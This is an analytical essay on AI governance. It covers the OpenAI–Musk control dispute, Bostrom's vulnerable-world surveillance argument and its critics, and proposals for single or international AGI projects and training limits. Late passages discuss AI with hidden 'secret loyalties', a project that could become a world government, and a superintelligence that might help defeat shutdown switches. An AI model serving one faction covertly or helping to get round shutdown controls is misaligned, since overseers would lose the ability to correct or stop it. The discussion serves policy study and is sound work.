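OpenAI began as a non-profit. By its own account, its founders agreed in the summer of 2017 that they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money for computers, and they began to negotiate over who would control it. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes an email of 13 September in which Musk's terms gave him the right to appoint four directors and gave Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He expected the board to grow to twelve or sixteen people, and with sixteen he would have a quarter of the votes.

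But under the terms in the same email, the board could add a new director only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two directors could therefore block a newcomer. Musk's four appointees could have kept his majority for as long as he liked, and everyone else would have had to trust him to give it up.

On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he didn't want such control, but they thought the negotiation had shown how much control mattered to him. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also asked Altman why he cared so much about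 being chief executive, and whether AGI was truly his main motive. Nine minutes later, Musk replied that he had had enough and that discussions were over. He resigned as co-chair the following February.

OpenAI published the exchange as a party to the lawsuit and chose the surrounding material, but the email is well documented. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes it among the emails that the court case revealed, and Futurism reports that it was an evidence exhibit. Tom's Hardware attributes the words about Hassabis creating a dictatorship to Musk, but in the full text, Sutskever and Brockman wrote them to describe what Musk feared.

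The case for founding OpenAI was roughly that AI was coming, whoever built it first might rule, and nobody should trust the current leader, so OpenAI should be first. Anyone can reason this way; Google's managers could have applied the argument to OpenAI, and Musk could apply it to both. OpenAI's own timeline ends with Musk starting a competitor, xAI, in 2023, though that doesn't establish his reasons. In the 2013 race model, a team that expects a rival's victory to end in dictatorship has high enmity, which makes disaster more likely. Hanson had warned in 2008 that talk of total victory could help cause a total war.

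The same belief produced the objection to Musk's terms. Founders who thought they were designing an ordinary company might have given their main investor his majority. Fear of a single winner therefore led OpenAI's founders both to compete and to look for checks on themselves, but the checks were easier to put off. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they hadn't pressed the question of control earlier because they had let the prospect of financial returns drive their decisions. In January 2018, Brockman wrote that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies, and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. The same email proposed special hardware, a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020.

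Fear of a dictator was not the only motive. Musk told the others in January 2018 that without dramatic action everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". A businessman might say the same of any dominant competitor. Google would probably have had ambitious rivals even if nobody had imagined a single machine ruling the world.

### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

In 2013, Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that might contain a black one. He developed the idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), starting with an alternative history. In it, physicists in the 1930s find that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Governments cannot keep the secret for long or remove those materials from the world. Extortionists, nihilists and people who merely want to see what would happen destroy many cities. Bostrom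 thought humanity was lucky that real bombs need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, a set of inventions will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he called the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes, states have no reliable way to settle their gravest conflicts, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

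Bostrom considered several remedies that would leave governments much as they are. He thought it hopeless to stop research altogether but sensible to avoid particular kinds, such as research into cheaper ways to enrich uranium. He thought making people kinder would help surprisingly little. If one person in a million would commit mass destruction given the means, a world of eight billion contains 8,000 such people. The number needed to ruin civilisation is unknown, but if it is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 8 and 8,000, there is about a 10 per cent chance that it is above 4,000. Only then would halving the dangerous group to 4,000 make a difference. Bostrom reasoned in the same way and guessed that halving the group would reduce the risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

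That left preventive policing, which would stop almost every dangerous individual before he acted, and global governance strong enough to settle the most dangerous disputes between states. If a new weapon favours whoever strikes first, the world needs global governance, because even a state that monitors its citizens perfectly can start a war. If one person could make a germ that kills billions, the world would need both, because someone could make it in any country that lacked preventive policing. Bostrom compared a state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. AI plays only a small part in the argument. In a note, he gave the race for superintelligence as an example of a competition that could push a leading developer to launch an unsafe system.

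Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive policing might look like. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both machines and people watch the officers for abuse. He calculated that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

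The names are presumably ironic, but Bostrom was serious in asking whether such a system is feasible. Even this system might not be good enough. Suppose each of the 8,000 dangerous people tries once to release a germ that would kill billions. If the police stop 99.99 per cent of the attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is still more than half. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, they could miss only about one attempt in 800,000.

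Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis was true, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it was false. He did not say whether stronger policing and global governance would be good on balance. He set most of their drawbacks aside because people already knew them, but he warned that despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion and that an intolerant majority could use it to enforce conformity. He also warned that a world government would be a "single point of failure", because political progress might end if a bad ideology captured it. He suggested designing any surveillance system to work only with the permission of several independent parties. His immediate proposals were modest, such as tracking dangerous biological materials and checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff.

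Two other passages make these caveats less comforting. A surveillance system takes years to build, but a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning, so Bostrom considered building the system early and leaving it on standby. He admitted that this meant building "turnkey totalitarianism" and running a risk even if nobody intended to turn the key. A superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would be very close to a singleton, and Bostrom wrote that such a power would be enough as far as the hypothesis was concerned, even if its means were not fully legitimate.

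The argument is also an incomplete basis for a decision. It gives a reason to think that catastrophe is more likely without a controller, but no reason to think that the controller would be less likely to become a tyrant, and the tags would help a tyrant. Bostrom replied that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic. His 2005 case for creating one singleton to prevent another had the same form and the same weakness, since a tyrant might capture the singleton it created.

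### Safety policy as a bid for control

The Next Web (2019) reduced Bostrom's remedies to stopping Google, getting everyone to agree on morals, creating a surveillance state and establishing a one-world government, but its writer added that Bostrom was not endorsing the hypothesis as correct.

More serious criticism came from inside the field. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom had written his paper, and Luke Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that the study of existential risk rested largely on three unusual beliefs: that there is value in exploring posthuman ways of living, that the best world is the one with the greatest total well-being, and that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now. They called this combination the "techno-utopian approach". They pointed out that under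 its definition of existential risk, a future in which humans live sustainably and equally for a billion years without major technological progress is a worst-case outcome, like extinction in a nuclear war, and they doubted that many people would agree.

Cremer and Kemp's case becomes much stronger if we combine that definition of existential catastrophe with a singleton. A world power with a duty to prevent every such catastrophe would have to overrule people who had freely chosen to stop developing technology. The few people who wrote the definition had unusual access to money and governments. Cremer and Kemp counted $196 million in grants that a single foundation, Open Philanthropy, had made by December 2021 for work on risks from AI, though not all of it concerned existential risk. They thought it highly risky to give a tiny minority privileged influence over the fate of the species,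 and more so when its ideas became policy.

Cremer and Kemp also argued that measures against a risk can create new risks, and that this field was especially prone to ignoring them. One of their examples was Bostrom's paper, because an authoritarian state might take over the surveillance it describes. They anticipated the defence that he was only speculating, and replied that he had published in a policy journal and promoted the argument in a magazine essay, a podcast and a TED talk with over 2.5 million views. In their view, the paper showed a willingness to consider, and even justify, measures that people would normally call unconscionable. In the book version of their paper (Cremer and Kemp 2024), they add that the approach suits elites who contribute to existential risk.

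The best reply is that Bostrom's 2019 argument doesn't need the techno-utopian beliefs. He deliberately set the threshold for devastation well below extinction because he thought that even people highly suspicious of surveillance would want more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. People can want that protection without caring about posthumans. Cremer and Kemp grant that the number of people who share a view has no bearing on whether it is right.

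But the reply doesn't answer their question about who decides. Bostrom wanted the police to be able to suppress acts that a very large majority of the population strongly condemns, and added that a very large majority of "power-weighted domestic stakeholders" should strongly condemn them too. This condition may be realistic, since a state can seldom ban what its most powerful members want to do, but it would give them something like a veto over which dangerous acts the system suppressed.

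Much of the dispute depends on the difference between describing a singleton and recommending one. Bostrom described one and gave a reason in its favour, but did not say that this reason outweighed the reasons against it. Readers may well take this as a recommendation anyway, because he explains the benefits at length and leaves the drawbacks for another day. His paper opens with a list of "policy implications", one of which is that a general defence against easy mass destruction would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. It ends by advising anyone with influence over policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes in those areas may be the only general solution. Cremer and Kemp are right that he was writing for people who make policy, but when they report that he argued for the need for extreme surveillance, they omit that his argument was conditional.

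Other critics went further. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, treat the paper as the most dramatic sign so far of where an uncritical embrace of security thinking could lead. "Uncritical" seems unfair to an author who warned of a single point of failure, though he invited the word by choosing to leave most objections aside. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, argues that attempts to solve existential risk once and for all would abolish politics, and that genocidal thinking originates in such attempts. Drawing on Hannah Arendt, it proposes building durable public institutions instead. This is a good objection to a final settlement of how everybody should live. It is weaker against permanent solutions to particular dangers, such as the eradication of smallpox, which did not end political disagreement.

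The hardest objection to answer may be a moral one that applies even if the single power is kind and everyone prospers. People would still live at its mercy, as a slave does with a kind master, and they would have had no say if one project took over before anybody could vote. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls the freedom they would lack non-domination. A defender can reply that people already live at the mercy of a few governments with nuclear weapons, and that a single power with proper limits and the consent of its citizens might dominate them less. That is a fair defense of a world republic founded slowly and openly, but it does little to justify a laboratory or a superpower that wins a race in a few months.

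Critics also point to the field's origins. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres write that a specifically transhumanist or techno-utopian world view helped to unify the field in the first decade of this century. (Émile Torres later became one of the field's best-known opponents.) This history is relevant to how people chose their subjects and definitions. But Beard and Torres also distinguish several waves of research with different values and methods, so a criticism of work from 2002 may not apply to someone who entered the field twenty years later.

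Müller and Spielkamp are concerned more with how attention and money are distributed than with world government. They argue that talk of superintelligence presents a speculative technology as inevitable, and that multiplying a small probability by a nearly infinite number of future people makes every present wrong look trivial. Such talk also suits AI companies, which can appear responsible by funding safety research while avoiding accountability for harm they are doing now. As an example of influence, they cite an Open Philanthropy fellowship that placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the US Senate's work on AI policy.

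The best answer to them is that safety rules can cost companies money, for example by forcing a developer to delay a product or admit inspectors. The fellowship is good evidence of access, but it doesn't show what the adviser recommended or whether the senator listened. The two camps also share more than either usually admits. Müller and Spielkamp say longtermists neglect how human rights violations can erode democracy and leave a society unable to deal with any catastrophe. Somebody who fears that an obedient AI will make its owner a tyrant should want stronger courts, elections and rights for much the same reason.

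### What did the idea cause?

Influence is easiest to document in Bostrom's own work. In 2019 he proposed global governance as a remedy for the kind of coordination failure he had discussed in the 2005 note. When he listed the possible benefits of surveillance and global governance, he cited his own 2006 publication, probably the journal version of that note.

His influence on other researchers was also large, but the usual evidence for it concerns his definition of existential risk. Cremer and Kemp found that the 2002 and 2013 papers containing this definition had 1,046 citations between them by May 2021, while one of the few papers that proposed another approach had 24. These citations show how widely people took up the definition, but not how many accepted a singleton as the remedy, since a researcher could easily cite it to warn against world government.

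The fear of dictatorship in the OpenAI emails resembles the concern about a singleton, but Sutskever and Brockman didn't use that term or cite anyone. They may have met the idea in *Superintelligence*, which came out the year before Altman's first email to Musk, but people feared dictators long before Bostrom wrote it. Better evidence of the book's influence would be a founder using the term, recommending the book while arguing about control, or saying that it had changed his mind.

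A proposal for inspectors or licences is not evidence of the singleton idea's influence either. Any rule against a dangerous technology gives power to whoever enforces it. The Baruch Plan would have done so in 1946, half a century before Bostrom began to use the word "singleton". Critics who suspect a bid for world rule need to show that the enforcer could also control taxation, territory and the rest of public life, or could easily come to do so. The freedom tags would meet that standard, unlike a register of large data centres.

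Even a text that had no influence on events can damage a cause, because opponents can quote it. Müller and Spielkamp mention the investor Peter Thiel, who warns that a world government would be an "apocalyptic" threat and might further constrain innovation. Thiel and AlgorithmWatch want nearly opposite things from AI policy, but both distrust the people who talk about existential risk. Thiel's warning is much harder to dismiss because some people in the field did favour a single world power. Yudkowsky called a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent", and Alexander wanted to install a gardener over the universe. Someone who now wants only a treaty on dangerous AI may have to explain why it isn't a step towards such a power before discussing its terms.

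## Can coordination be had without a single ruler?

Whether a treaty on dangerous AI would be a step towards a single world power depends partly on what counts as one. Bostrom's definition of a singleton excludes a treaty that any country can ignore and face only some bad publicity. But it arguably includes an alliance whose members can jointly overpower any country that breaks the rules, and reliably act together when one does. The members could also redraw that country's borders and tax its people if they agreed to, although they may not want to govern anyone.

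Many people who would hate to live under a world ruler would welcome a global alliance if its only job were to stop engineered plagues. They would be accepting one kind of singleton in Bostrom's sense, so the word doesn't describe present disagreements well. Almost everybody in the debate wants somebody to prevent a few terrible acts everywhere, but they disagree about how much else that body should control and whether anyone could later take that control away.

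### What comes under one authority?

At a minimum, countries could centralise a short list of prohibitions. They could go further and let one project build all the most capable AI while everyone else stopped. Or they could give one government, person or machine the final say on everything. People could later undo some forms of each arrangement, but probably not others.

| What one authority controls | People could undo it | They probably could not |
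|---|---|---|
| A few prohibitions | A treaty that lapses unless its members renew it | Machines that enforce the rules everywhere and accept no amendment |
| AI development | A joint project whose members can shut down its data centres | A joint project that has built a superintelligence and guards itself |
| Everything | A world republic whose voters can dissolve it | A ruler with an obedient AI and no rivals |

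Enforcing even a short list of rules can require a great deal of power. Bostrom's imaginary "freedom tags" recorded everything everyone did, mainly to enforce a ban on mass destruction. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, discusses superintelligent surveillance as a way to prevent "galactic anarchy" when people settle space. The title recalls the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people. Such a watchman would have few duties, but it would be hard to recall once it had left for another galaxy.

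### The case for many powers

Pluralists want billions of people to have access to many different AI systems, so that no single mistake or villain can ruin everything. They point out that plural societies have generally done more for their people's freedom and welfare than centralised ones, and that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. They expect accidents and crimes with AI, as with every invention since the printing press, but they think nearly all of those inventions improved life overall. They also argue that anyone who wants a single controller should have to produce much stronger evidence, because the fear of concentrated power is based on a century of experience, while the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments.

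The historical argument for pluralism is good, but it supports something more limited than giving everyone access to every technology. The successful plural societies all had governments, which kept nerve gas and nuclear bombs out of private hands. Their success is evidence for having several states, each able to restrain its own citizens. History also can't include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to write it. Experience with AI also bears on the burden of proof, so pluralists need to recheck that part of their case with each generation of systems.

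Hanson worries that central control would gradually stop working. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he compares systems that keep improving with systems that decay. Life on Earth has kept spreading and innovating, but each organism ages and dies. Large software systems become harder to change as programmers add interdependent parts, until someone discards them and starts again. Older firms grow more slowly, industries with very few firms innovate less, and empires fall. He asks which group global governance would belong to, and doesn't claim to know.

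In most of these examples, the decay does limited harm because something younger takes over. A declining firm loses its customers to a new one, but a world government would have no competitor to replace it. Bostrom suggested in 2005 that a superintelligent singleton might use evolutionary algorithms, programs that generate variations and keep the most successful, to increase the diversity within it. This might work well for music or manufacturing, but it would be much harder to use on the government itself, because a singleton has to be able to prevent contests to replace the ruler.

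In his essay for the Cato Institute, Somin argues that governments now compete for trade, investment and productive workers, which gives them a reason to adopt better policies and limits how heavily they can tax. But separate governments can still adopt similar policies. Hanson observes that officials and experts around the world already form one community, and that countries are reluctant to depart from its consensus on matters such as medicine, finance and nuclear power. The world could therefore lose much of the benefit of competition even without a single ruler.

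If central governments do rot, a world tyranny might rot too, which should slightly reassure people who fear one that lasts forever. Hanson later cited a 2023 study, co-written by Luke Kemp, as further evidence that ancient states decayed with time. But his *Beware Competent World Govt* is less reassuring. He has long promoted futarchy, a system in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. If futarchy worked as well as he hopes, a world government could use it to rule competently. If that government's goal were to last as long as possible while pleasing its residents, it might prevent any rival from arising while humanity dwindled comfortably to extinction.

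These worries apply mainly to a monopoly on AI development, or to control of everything. They apply less to a narrow ban, such as one on building plagues, because halting progress in that field is the ban's purpose. But even a narrow rule can do wider damage. Hanson gives the example of nuclear power, arguing that strict, globally coordinated regulation raised costs so much that the industry never fulfilled its potential.

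### Could secure power make a ruler better?

Some people who worry about AI have reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They would prefer to slow AI down, but if that fails, they think the least bad outcome might be for one person, or preferably a small cooperative group, to have secure control of an obedient superintelligence. They accept that power has usually come with cruelty, but they blame the cruelty on the struggle to get and keep power.

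On this view, most people wish others more good than harm, but rulers have had three strong reasons to behave badly. They feared their rivals, since a king who lost his throne often lost his life and his family. They needed other people's labour and land. Leopold II of Belgium, for instance, brutalised the people of the Congo for rubber. And their subordinates lied to them. A Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, slaughtered so many animals that output fell for years, and eventually killed himself. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and no need of anyone's labour. He could make everybody rich while giving up almost nothing, get honest advice whenever he asked, and spend centuries reconsidering his opinions.

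This argument identifies real causes of misery. But nobody has ever had this kind of power, so although defenders can say that every cruel ruler in history was insecure, they can't point to a secure one who improved. The nearest cases, Stalin and Mao at the height of their power, aren't encouraging. A defender could reply that Stalin lived in fear of plots, and he probably did, but he had killed most of the plausible plotters, so it is hard to say how much security would have been enough.

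Good advice also doesn't help a ruler who doesn't want it. In 1959 the Chinese defence minister, Peng Dehuai, told Mao that the Great Leap Forward was going badly. Mao dismissed him, and the famine continued. An honest AI would be harder to fool than Mao's officials were, but if it was also obedient, its owner could order it to stop raising the problem.

People can be cruel for reasons other than fear, greed and ignorance. Someone who believes that heresy damns people for eternity may persecute heretics for their own good, even when he is perfectly safe himself. Someone who enjoys being above others needs others to be below him, and no amount of wealth changes that. With time to reflect, these people might lose such motives, or they might act on them more consistently.

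The choice of ruler also matters a great deal. If one person in a hundred enjoys cruelty, and such people are ten times as likely as anyone else to seek and win supreme power, about 9 per cent of supreme rulers would enjoy cruelty. A group would be safer, because if five rulers decided by majority and each had a 9 per cent chance of being cruel, the chance of a cruel majority would be only about 0.6 per cent. This assumes their characters are independent, which would be false if they had picked one another.

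People who accept the argument can grant a risk of several per cent and still prefer that risk to the alternative they imagine, in which many people own AI systems that can design new weapons and build better AI. Defenders would have to prepare for every kind of attack, because attackers would need only one to succeed, and whoever was most willing to strike first would have an advantage. Preventing this would require watching every workshop and computer on Earth, which would itself concentrate power.

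This half of the argument seems stronger, but it compares only two extremes. A handful of governments might control the most dangerous systems and watch one another. Or a common authority might ban certain weapons and regulate nothing else. It would need enough power to find and stop the weapons, but it wouldn't need to give one person control over the future.

### One Western project or several

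A more immediate question is whether the United States and its allies should merge their leading AI efforts. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, concludes that it is very unclear whether this would be good. They tentatively guess that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

The usual argument for merging AI projects is that fewer competitors would take fewer risks. Davidson and Hadshar think the benefit may be small, because teams could still race inside a single project and regulators could slow several companies without merging them. Competitors also have reasons to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. The West might gain a longer lead over China by pooling its chips, and so be able to slow down at a critical moment, but China might respond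 by merging its own projects or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. The effect on theft is also uncertain, since spies would have fewer targets but much more reason to attack the one that remained.

The effect on power is clearer. When there are several projects, outsiders who understand the technology can expose a competitor's misconduct, but if there were only one, hardly anybody would be able to notice a "secret loyalty", a hidden disposition that makes an AI serve one person. The rest of the world would probably get worse access to advanced AI, because no competitor would push the project to sell its best systems. The project would also be closer to the American government, which would leave fewer independent centres of power. Its founders could write in checks and balances, but these would last only as long as the people in charge chose to keep them, whereas companies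 can go on competing without anyone's permission.

Davidson and Hadshar's guess depends on their other estimates. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, so even a merger that eliminated this danger would reduce the risk by less than 10 percentage points. Someone who put the chance at 50 per cent might accept a large added risk of dictatorship to reduce it. Davidson and Hadshar say they haven't modelled the trade-off.

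They would rather improve whichever arrangement arises than push for a merger. A single project could be limited to basic training and safety testing, while many private companies adapt and sell its models. Separate companies could be required to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable AI. A government could also stop one company from getting too far ahead by making it sell its competitors any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Each of these measures would centralise one dangerous step and leave the rest to others.

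The philosopher William MacAskill would centralise more, provided no single country was in charge. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he tentatively favours a joint project with a monopoly on developing AGI, run mainly by democracies. A monopoly could pause for a few months at a dangerous point without being overtaken. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban all frontier training outside the project. Other countries that agreed to stop such training would get cheap access, equity and promises to respect their sovereignty.

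The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, so it could take most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and whether to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six founders. The allies could therefore block major decisions, but couldn't make them without the United States. Companies could buy shares from the 23 per cent set aside for later members, but only countries could vote. If companies bought all of those shares, and the treaty counted only votes that somebody could cast, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, just over two thirds. The allies could then block a major decision only through the six-founder requirement.

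MacAskill defends the unequal votes as realistic because he thinks the United States would probably dominate AI without the plan. The unequal votes make the proposal more plausible, but they leave most of humanity with a share of the proceeds and almost no say.

### Shares instead of a treaty

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) proposes that one or more ordinary companies develop AGI under government regulation, with people and states worldwide free to buy shares. This is the most recent evidence of Bostrom's position, and it suggests that he does not favor building a world government first. In a preamble for LessWrong, he calls the proposal "basically the status quo" and says that he has no great conviction about it, but wants people to be able to compare it with other options.

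His main reason is that courts, investors and governments already know how property works, whereas a new world body would have no record and might take decades to create. Foreign investors would also have less reason to sabotage a project they partly owned. He thinks the arrangement would be fairer than an American state monopoly, and supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everybody has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2 per cent of humanity, owned a project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for current ownership of the world's shares.

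Both figures show extreme inequality, and neither measures control. Bostrom suggests that a company could have several classes of share, for example with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If the founders kept 1 per cent of the shares in the top class and the public held the rest in the bottom one, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says that votes should ideally be widespread too, but the founders would have strong reasons to disagree.

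He also considers giving other countries a way to stop the host government from seizing the company. Each of *M* countries would regularly send a coded message to the data centres, which would run only while at least *N* messages arrived. To let any *k* countries stop the data centres, but no smaller group, *N* must equal *M − k + 1*. With nine countries and a threshold of six, the data centres would need four messages, so they would keep running if five countries refused but shut down if a sixth did.

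Bostrom still leaves room for central control. He is neutral between one company and several, and in the one-company version the American government might suppress competitors or force them to merge. He intends the plan for the period before full superintelligence and leaves open what should come after. But he names extreme concentrations of power as a special danger alongside misaligned AI, and he considers it an advantage of the plan that the company and the government would limit each other.

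Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if an intelligence explosion is fast and concentrated enough, the first AGI project might become a world government in practice, whether or not anyone intended it. Company boards were not designed to hold political power. A chief executive could outwit the board, or ignore it once the AI worked, and even an honest board would answer mainly to the largest shareholders. Forethought therefore prefers a project led by several democratic governments. This objection makes Bostrom's plan look much worse unless governments remain stronger than the company.

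### Does attack beat defence?

How much central control the world needs depends on how much harm a few people could do without it. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, asks whether anyone will discover a "recipe for ruin", a simple, cheap procedure that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen, a scientist who once worked on AI, expects someone to find one eventually if research continues under present institutions, and thinks superintelligence would make this happen sooner.

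He admits that he relies partly on intuition. He suggests that physicists and chemists have seen how much destructive power can lie hidden in ordinary matter, while economists have less feeling for this and tend to find such dangers less convincing. His best evidence is that surprises have happened before. Researchers once accidentally made mousepox far deadlier, and later work produced a form that killed even vaccinated mice. A few such cases show that recipes for ruin are possible, but not how soon one will appear.

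Whether a discovery is ruinous also depends on how people have prepared for it. A germ that would devastate one population might not harm another that was already immune. If people can build defences against most new weapons before those weapons appear, pluralists are largely right, and funding vaccines and secure software would do more good than a world policeman. Nielsen calls a recipe "dominant" if it is extremely hard to defend against in any circumstances. A plague that spread too fast for any vaccine to contain might be one. Even a plural world would need a common prohibition on dominant recipes.

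None of this is a reason to prefer a single ruler to shared rules. Nielsen notes that an obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage serving a head of state, as well as serving a doomsday cult.

### A limit on dangerous training

The narrowest useful agreement might be a limit on training. Suppose ten states own nearly all the world's advanced chips and agree that nobody may carry out an especially large training run without approval. As an invented example, such a run might need 100,000 chips for 100 days, or 10 million chip-days.

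For this to work, the ten states need one definition of a forbidden run, a shared register of chips, and inspectors who can enter any large data centre at short notice. They also need a body that can decide whether a member has cheated, without giving the accused a veto. The Baruch plan failed over the veto in 1946. The states also have to agree beforehand what happens if a member is found to have cheated.

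Separate governments can keep control of almost everything else. Each state can choose its own companies, tax them as it likes, write its own laws on privacy and employment, and prosecute its own offenders. Inspectors may not need to read anybody's data if equipment can report only how much computing a site has done, though somebody would first have to show that a cheat couldn't make it give false readings. Punishment needn't require a world army, because the manufacture of advanced chips depends on a few countries, which could refuse to supply a violator. This is partly why MacAskill wants several of those countries to be founders of his project.

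An arrangement like this is not a singleton, because its members keep their armies and can withdraw. Preferably, they would have to give notice further in advance than the time a forbidden training run would take. But the arrangement may gain more power over its members with time.

Suppose a member has hidden 5,000 chips and would at first need 2,000 days, about five and a half years, to complete a forbidden run. Suppose also that better methods halve the computing required every year. If the member waits two years before starting, it will need only 500 days and will finish about 3.4 years from now. Waiting also makes it harder to catch. If inspectors have an even chance each year of finding a hidden site while it is running, a member that starts immediately has about a 2 per cent chance of escaping detection, compared with about 39 per cent for one that waits two years.

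The members would therefore have to keep lowering the limit. After ten years at the same rate, the forbidden run would take under 10,000 chip-days, which about 27 chips could complete in a year. Inspectors who began with a few enormous buildings would then have to check small offices too. If lowering the limit required everyone's consent, one member could block it. If a majority could impose it, the authority would gradually gain the right to inspect almost anywhere, and a treaty among ten sovereign states could lead to something like the surveillance in Bostrom's vulnerable world.

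The rate in this example is invented, and chips will also change. But unless the computing needed for dangerous training stops falling, a fixed limit only delays that training, and people would have to use the delay to build defences or learn how to make more capable AI safe. An agreement of this kind is much easier to defend as a ten- or twenty-year delay than as a permanent settlement.

### Giving power back

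A temporary authority is much less frightening than a permanent one, if it really is temporary. MacAskill's draft treaty would be an interim arrangement, with a permanent one to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The idea is that people will design better institutions once they have had more time to think and can ask advanced AI for help. They would also need to settle questions nobody has faced before. Forethought's note points out that if each person had a vote, a country could gain control by creating digital citizens as fast as possible, so it favours fixed shares for each country.

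The precedent for MacAskill's proposal is Intelsat, an international consortium that built a satellite network. The United States dominated it at first, but later arrangements gave other countries more influence, so a leading power will sometimes share control as scheduled. However, Intelsat could never have conquered its members, and they had alternatives. The Soviet Union and its allies built a rival network, Intersputnik, and several countries launched their own satellites. Members of MacAskill's project would have promised not to build their own AGI, so they would have fewer alternatives when they needed them.

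By the end of five years, the project might already have a superintelligence. Forethought accepts that if the project gained a decisive lead, it could return power to others, but that this would be "the project's choice". MacAskill's safeguards are meant to keep the project from reaching that point. The founders' leaders would have access to switches that shut down the data centres, and the AI's trained parameters would be encrypted and divided among the founders, if technically possible. But half the data centres would be in the United States, where American soldiers could guard them while engineers looked for a way round the switches. The safeguards would probably work best before the project had an AI clever enough to help defeat them.

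One advantage of a training limit is that the authority enforcing it doesn't have to own a superintelligence. If the authority became oppressive, its members could recall their inspectors and stop paying for it. But a member could also withdraw because it had found a way to win the race to superintelligence.
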